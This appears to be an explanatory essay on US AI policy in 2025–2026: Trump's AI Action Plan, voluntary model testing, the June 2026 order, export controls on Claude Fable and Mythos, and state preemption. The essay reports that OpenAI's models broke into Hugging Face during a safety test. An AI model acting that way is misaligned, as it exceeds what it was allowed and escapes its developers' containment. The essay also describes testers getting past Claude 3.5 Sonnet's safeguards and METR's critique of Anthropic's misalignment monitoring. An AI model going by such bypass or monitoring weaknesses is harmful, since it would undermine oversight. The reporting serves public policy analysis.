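Her first criticism concerned ideological bias. The plan directs NIST to delete references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its guide to managing AI risk. It also restricts federal contracts to developers whose language models are free of "top-down ideological bias." Mason Kortz, one of her two Harvard experts, replied that models err in every political direction. Google's Gemini had generated images of Black founding fathers, and other systems drew doctors as white men far more often than the profession warrants. Kortz attributes both mistakes to the models' poor grasp of context, which is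 a better explanation than deliberate liberal bias. Mack's article calls the policy a disguised way to censor AI. That overstates a rule on government purchases, though a company that wants federal contracts may well change the product it sells to everyone.

On energy, Mack objected to the plan's proposal to weaken rules under the Clean Air and Clean Water Acts to speed up building permits. She cited xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which allegedly ran 35 gas turbines in Memphis for over a year without air quality permits. She also reported that Google's emissions rose 48 percent between 2019 and 2024 as the company built up its AI infrastructure, though they dipped in the latest year. The Memphis case supports her fear of local pollution better than the Google figure supports a claim about AI, since Google runs data centers for many other purposes. Neither criticism concerns catastrophic risk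 from AI as defined here, although the Bulletin's board counts climate change among the gravest threats.

Mack also cited a warning from Kortz's colleague Alejandra Caraballo that people should not trust AI with original research, such as determining how fast the universe expands. That judgment is out of date in mathematics. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

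### The race with China

The White House wants to "cement" American dominance in AI. Mack contrasted this with the plan that China released three days later, in which Premier Li Qiang promised to share AI with other countries, especially poorer ones. She saw the two plans as opposites that would intensify the race. But the American plan also seeks to spread the country's AI abroad, and a government that gives AI to developing countries is competing for influence in the same contest that Cetin described.

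Caraballo expected the race to prove futile because others would catch up. She told Mack that an American advantage might be "fleeting for a year or two." Sixteen months later, the US still had a short lead. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores from Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, to calculate the gap between open-weight and closed models on December 3. The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind them.

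Caraballo was guessing how long a lead would last, but Raschka's figure measures how far one group of models trails another, and a country can stay three months ahead for years. The figure also leaves out unreleased models. So her forecast has not yet failed or come true, but her reasoning, that scale alone no longer guarantees dominance, looks sound.

Even a lead of about three months has some value, because if a dangerous ability appears first in a closed American model, people have some time to repair software or warn DNA suppliers before anyone can download a model that has it. But the administration can also cite the short lead as a reason to avoid delay, since the ninety-day review in the draft order of May 2026 could have lasted about as long as the gap Raschka estimated. The shorter the lead, the more harm any delay does and the more important it is to use the time well. Mack's article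 treats the race as a waste of effort and does not discuss this trade-off, which is where the race bears most directly on catastrophic risk.

### The safety proposals in the plan

The plan also contains proposals that readers of Mack's article would not expect from an administration determined to dismantle regulation. In the plan, the White House conceded that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and that this makes them hard to use where lives are at stake. Six months later, the Bulletin's board expressed much the same worry about AI in nuclear command.

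| Subject | AI Action Plan | Mack's report |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (explaining why a model gives a particular output) | A research program under DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, which also covers control of AI and resistance to attack | No mention |
| Model evaluation | Guidelines for federal agencies, secure test sites, and meetings at least twice a year to share methods | No mention |
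| Biosecurity | A requirement that institutions with federal research money use suppliers of synthetic DNA that screen orders and customers | No mention |
| Open models | Federal support, while developers decide whether to release a model | A brief mention of opportunities for collaboration |

The biosecurity proposal continues the approach of Biden's order and leaves the same gap for privately funded laboratories. On open models, the White House sided with Cetin, arguing that they could become global standards and therefore have "geostrategic value." It did not weigh, in that passage, the danger of someone misusing a model that cannot be withdrawn once released.

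Mack's omissions make the plan look more careless about catastrophic risk than it is, but they don't make her headline wrong about companies. As AGORA notes, the plan applies mainly to the government. Its passages on interpretability and evaluation fund research and advise agencies, but don't require any developer to test a model or report a danger.

The Bulletin had already covered interpretability in early 2025, in Abi Olvera's *Why nobody can see inside AI's black box*, which it listed soon after the memos. After the plan, much of its technology coverage turned to the power of AI companies, the subject of the AI Power Trip series and of the review of 2025 sent to newsletter readers on January 1 (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). Its articles on nuclear weapons did more to fill the gap. In December 2025 it announced an article on the United Nations' first resolution on AI in nuclear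 command and control (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025), and Slovic and Lin's article followed ten months later. Both concern how governments use AI in a nuclear crisis, not the plan's proposals on interpretability and DNA screening.

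## Who should test AI models and who should write the law

The Action Plan's proposals on model evaluation depended on companies letting federal officials examine their models, which some already did. People who worry about catastrophic risk disagree over whether this cooperation is enough and, if not, whether Congress, the states or the president should make the rules.

### Testing by agreement

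In August 2024 the AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would also suggest safety improvements to both companies, working with its British counterpart. No law required the companies to sign, and the institute could not stop them from releasing a model.

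The American and British institutes used this access to test a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They examined its knowledge of biology and its safeguards against harmful answers. The American testers used attacks that were already public and got past the built-in safeguards in most cases. *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* (2024), from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wanted binding rules, calls the results alarming. The results do show that government testers can find weaknesses in a careful company's product. But the institutes published their findings about four weeks after Anthropic released the model, so outsiders learned of the weak safeguards when it was already in use.

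In November 2024 the institute also set up a national security taskforce called TRAINS. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists its first members, including the National Security Agency (NSA), the National Institutes of Health and ten of the Energy Department's laboratories. These bodies know things that an AI company may not, such as which details of a weapon's design are secret. The taskforce covered subjects ranging from nuclear and biological security to cyberattack, so it dealt with catastrophic risk more directly than most of Biden's order did.

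When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025, he told it to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. This resembles Scheirer's distinction between real and speculative concerns, and it leaves unclear whether the institute will study loss of control. The new name alone is weak evidence of a change in priorities, because Britain also dropped "Safety" from its institute's name, replacing it with "Security".

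Much of the work continued. By May 2026 the taskforce had members from more than ten agencies, according to NIST. CAISI evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, according to a list of NIST announcements, and in 2026 it tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3, with the British institute, UK AISI. UK AISI reports that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability. Officials learn from such evaluations how much time they have before a dangerous ability spreads. CAISI needs no one's consent to evaluate an open-weight model, but it can examine an unreleased American model only if the developer agrees.

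Bulletin articles about the institute or CAISI are hard to find, although both bodies have studied the biological dangers that the Bulletin's board has raised each January since 2024.

### The order of June 2, 2026

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump's order on frontier models, gave security agencies the leading role. Officials had sixty days to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models." NIST has only a consulting role, and the order does not name CAISI.

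A developer can ask officials whether a model qualifies and then give them access to it. Early accounts, such as *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026), described up to thirty days of access before release. The order itself specifies that the thirty days end at the planned release to "other trusted partners," a selected group that gets the model early, partly to strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure. If the public release comes later, officials have more time to react. But thirty days is a maximum, and the order sets no minimum.

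The order gives officials no power to block a release and expressly denies that it authorizes compulsory licensing.

| | Biden's reporting duty, 2023 | Institute's agreements, 2024 | Trump's order, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | Compulsory | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Models covered | At first, those trained with more than 10^26 operations | Major new models from OpenAI and Anthropic | Those that pass a classified threshold for cyber ability |
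| What officials receive | Results of the company's own tests | Access to the model | Access to the model |
| Dangers considered | Biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber misuse, and evasion of human control | A range of capabilities and safety risks | Mainly cyberattack |
| Power to block a release | None | None | None |

On paper, the 2024 agreements provided direct access to models and covered a broad range of dangers, but a company could refuse to sign one. Trump's order is also voluntary, and it focuses more narrowly on hacking. That focus is understandable, since the order followed Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos, a model that exposed tens of thousands of software vulnerabilities, according to Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*. The order also set up a clearinghouse to find such flaws and distribute repairs, which could reduce the danger even if a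 developer refused to share its model.

Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, praised the order as the framework for a workable system but objected that Trump had not made it mandatory. Trump may have lacked the authority to do so. Just Security argues that a licensing requirement would have needed either an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new law from Congress.

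A review tied to release also misses harm that happens earlier. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) uses the case to show that some of the riskiest behavior can appear before release, and reports that testers are struggling with the pace of new models and the cost of computing. Thirty days of access to a finished model would not have prevented the break-in. To address loss of control, officials would need to know how a company contains its models during development, and the order does not require anyone to tell them.

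### Export controls on Claude Fable and Mythos

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration used a different power, export controls. The Commerce Department told Anthropic in a letter to deny all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) recounts that Anthropic could not sort users by nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone. The administration lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards.

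The Bulletin covered the affair on June 28 in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control frameworks* (Sherman, 2026), part of the series that the Future of Life Institute supports. Justin Sherman argues mainly from history that export controls on intangible goods such as software and data have done far worse than controls on physical ones. A file is harder for customs officers to stop than a crate of machine parts because it can cross a border unseen and leave a copy behind.

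This history applies most clearly to open-weight models, which a developer cannot recall. Fable was different because Anthropic ran it for its users and could switch it off. The control on Fable failed because it also cut off the Americans it was supposed to leave alone. Cody adds that comparable capabilities remained available elsewhere, so the shutdown did little to keep them from a determined attacker. But the government did get additional safeguards as a result, which a purely voluntary review might not have produced.

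The episode also made voluntary government requests harder to refuse. On June 26, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, argues that no company could ignore such a request after seeing what happened to Anthropic. The administration reportedly completed the framework required by the June order in early August but did not publish it. It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) asked which models it covered.

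Two cases in one month are weak evidence of a licensing system, and Conner works for a think tank opposed to Trump. But he is right that officials influenced when two leading companies could release their models and had no published standard for doing so. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, similarly called the process "almost vibes-based," according to PYMNTS, which cites Politico. Khan also complained that the administration had done no preparatory work, which is an overstatement given CAISI's evaluations and the taskforce, though the June order gave CAISI no named role.

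Marcus complained in 2023 that nobody could stop a dangerous release. By the summer of 2026 the government had shown that it could, at least for a while, but it still lacked the review by independent scientists that he had also wanted. The Bulletin's response to the June order is hard to find, and Sherman's article discusses whether export controls work but doesn't address what officials should test.

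### How far outsiders can check a company

The argument for voluntary testing is stronger if companies judge their own models well. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 is a good case to examine, because the company published its reasoning and let METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, criticize it.

Anthropic concluded that its July 2026 models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as their best guess, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.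 Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

So outsiders accepted Anthropic's conclusion but not its argument. That matters for policy because limited ability is only a temporary reason for reassurance. If the next model is more capable and the method cannot detect the higher risk, the next report could reach the same conclusion when it is no longer true.

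Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

METR got much more access for a second project, on how far AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, and the redactions may even serve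 safety, but they leave readers to take METR's judgment largely on trust.

Government testers could solve part of this problem, since officials can read trade secrets without publishing them. They would still need a legal right to see the evidence, because otherwise a company could stop cooperating when the findings became embarrassing. Anthropic's openness is also little help in judging a competitor that invites no reviewers.

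The administration chose another voluntary arrangement, an accord on "super intelligence" that Trump and six AI companies signed on September 29, 2026. The companies accepted internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. METR's experience suggests that a binding rule would have to specify what auditors may see and publish, and whether the company can veto their report.

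### Did Trump ban states from regulating AI?

While the federal government relied on voluntary measures, some states passed laws. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents. The ten-year ban that the Senate rejected 99 to 1 would have stopped states from enforcing most such laws and would not have replaced them with a federal safety rule.

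Trump's order of December 11, 2025, told the attorney general to create a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws and withhold some broadband money from states that had them, and it asked federal agencies to consider their own rules that might override state law. The order did not ban states from regulating AI, although Steve Fetter of the Bulletin's Science and Security Board said in January 2026 that Trump had "banned states" from doing so.

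A state law remains in force unless a court suspends it or valid federal law displaces it. The law firm MBHB's *The Viability of Trump's AI Executive Order* explains that the order cannot preempt state law because it is not itself federal law in the constitutional sense. Agency rules might preempt it, but courts require clear authority from Congress before an agency decides a question of great national importance. Another law firm, DWT (2025), was certain that states would challenge any concrete steps to carry out the order.

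Fetter's words would accurately describe the ban that the Senate rejected, but with the December order Trump was trying to deter states from regulating AI. The threat of a lawsuit or the loss of federal money may still lead a small state to drop a bill, but a governor who believed Fetter might think that the state had no choice.

### One national rule or many state laws

The administration mainly argues that a "patchwork" of state laws makes it harder to develop AI and win the race with China. A company usually trains one model for the whole country and cannot easily build a separate version for each state. The strictest large state can therefore set the rule for everyone, although voters elsewhere had no say in it.

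There is a better argument for federal rules on catastrophic risk, though the administration has emphasized it less. A pandemic would spread across state borders, and the knowledge needed to test whether an AI model could help cause one is largely in federal laboratories and intelligence agencies. California cannot order the NSA to share a classified test. A national rule could also cover a developer that moved its headquarters to avoid a strict state.

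These are reasons for Congress to pass a good federal law, but they do not justify removing state laws before one exists. SB 53 is modest, but it binds companies, whereas the June order and the September accord let them refuse. A federal law could also set a minimum and let states add to it, which would protect people if the federal standard were weak. Some of the patchwork of state laws would then remain.

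The December order called for a uniform federal law that would preempt state laws. The White House had delayed an earlier draft amid opposition in Congress, including from Republicans, according to Morrison Foerster (2025). The final version added limits on what the White House should ask Congress to preempt. It exempted state laws on child safety, data centers and a state's own use of AI, for example, but did not name laws on catastrophic risk.

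The White House's March 2026 recommendations to Congress advise against any new regulatory body for AI and favor regulation by sector, according to Newstex's *What the White House AI content licensing plan means for creators*. Regulation by sector could work for a medical device or a self-driving car, which already have regulators, but it works less well for a general-purpose model that could help someone make a pathogen, because no existing regulator is responsible for the model as a whole. CAISI has relevant experience but cannot compel a developer to do anything. Built In also calls much of the document vague about what Congress should do.

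### Bills in Congress

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers to take part in an Energy Department testing program before deploying their most advanced systems. The bill comes much closer to the prior approval that Marcus wanted than either president's order does.

Senator Edward Markey, Representative Ted Lieu and others introduced an older proposal, the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, in 2023. It would forbid spending federal money on an autonomous system that launches a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. The act would put into law a principle that Biden and Xi Jinping later agreed on, and a new president could not cancel it alone. It would not prevent the disaster that Slovic and Lin described, in which a human makes the decision.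 Bulletin articles that examine particular bills in detail are hard to find, so it is difficult to say which bills the magazine's contributors would support.

In a Center for American Progress article, Conner asks Congress to set clear requirements for frontier models and to give the president a temporary power to restrict one. He wants that power limited by compulsory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional veto. This is a sensible answer to the Fable affair. If a model could help someone cause a catastrophe, officials would need to act within days, but a company or the public should be able to find out why. Conner mentions the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to address some of these issues.

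In the fall of 2026, a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress leaked. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes it as a variation on the Frontier Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI policy closely, did not think it was clearly better than passing nothing, because it would preempt so much state law. In the same article, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replies to Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, and points out that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than California passed. A developer can thus support strict state rules while Congress does nothing and still prefer a single federal law. Calvin had also objected that the draft seemed to set a very high bar for the federal government to block an AI system.
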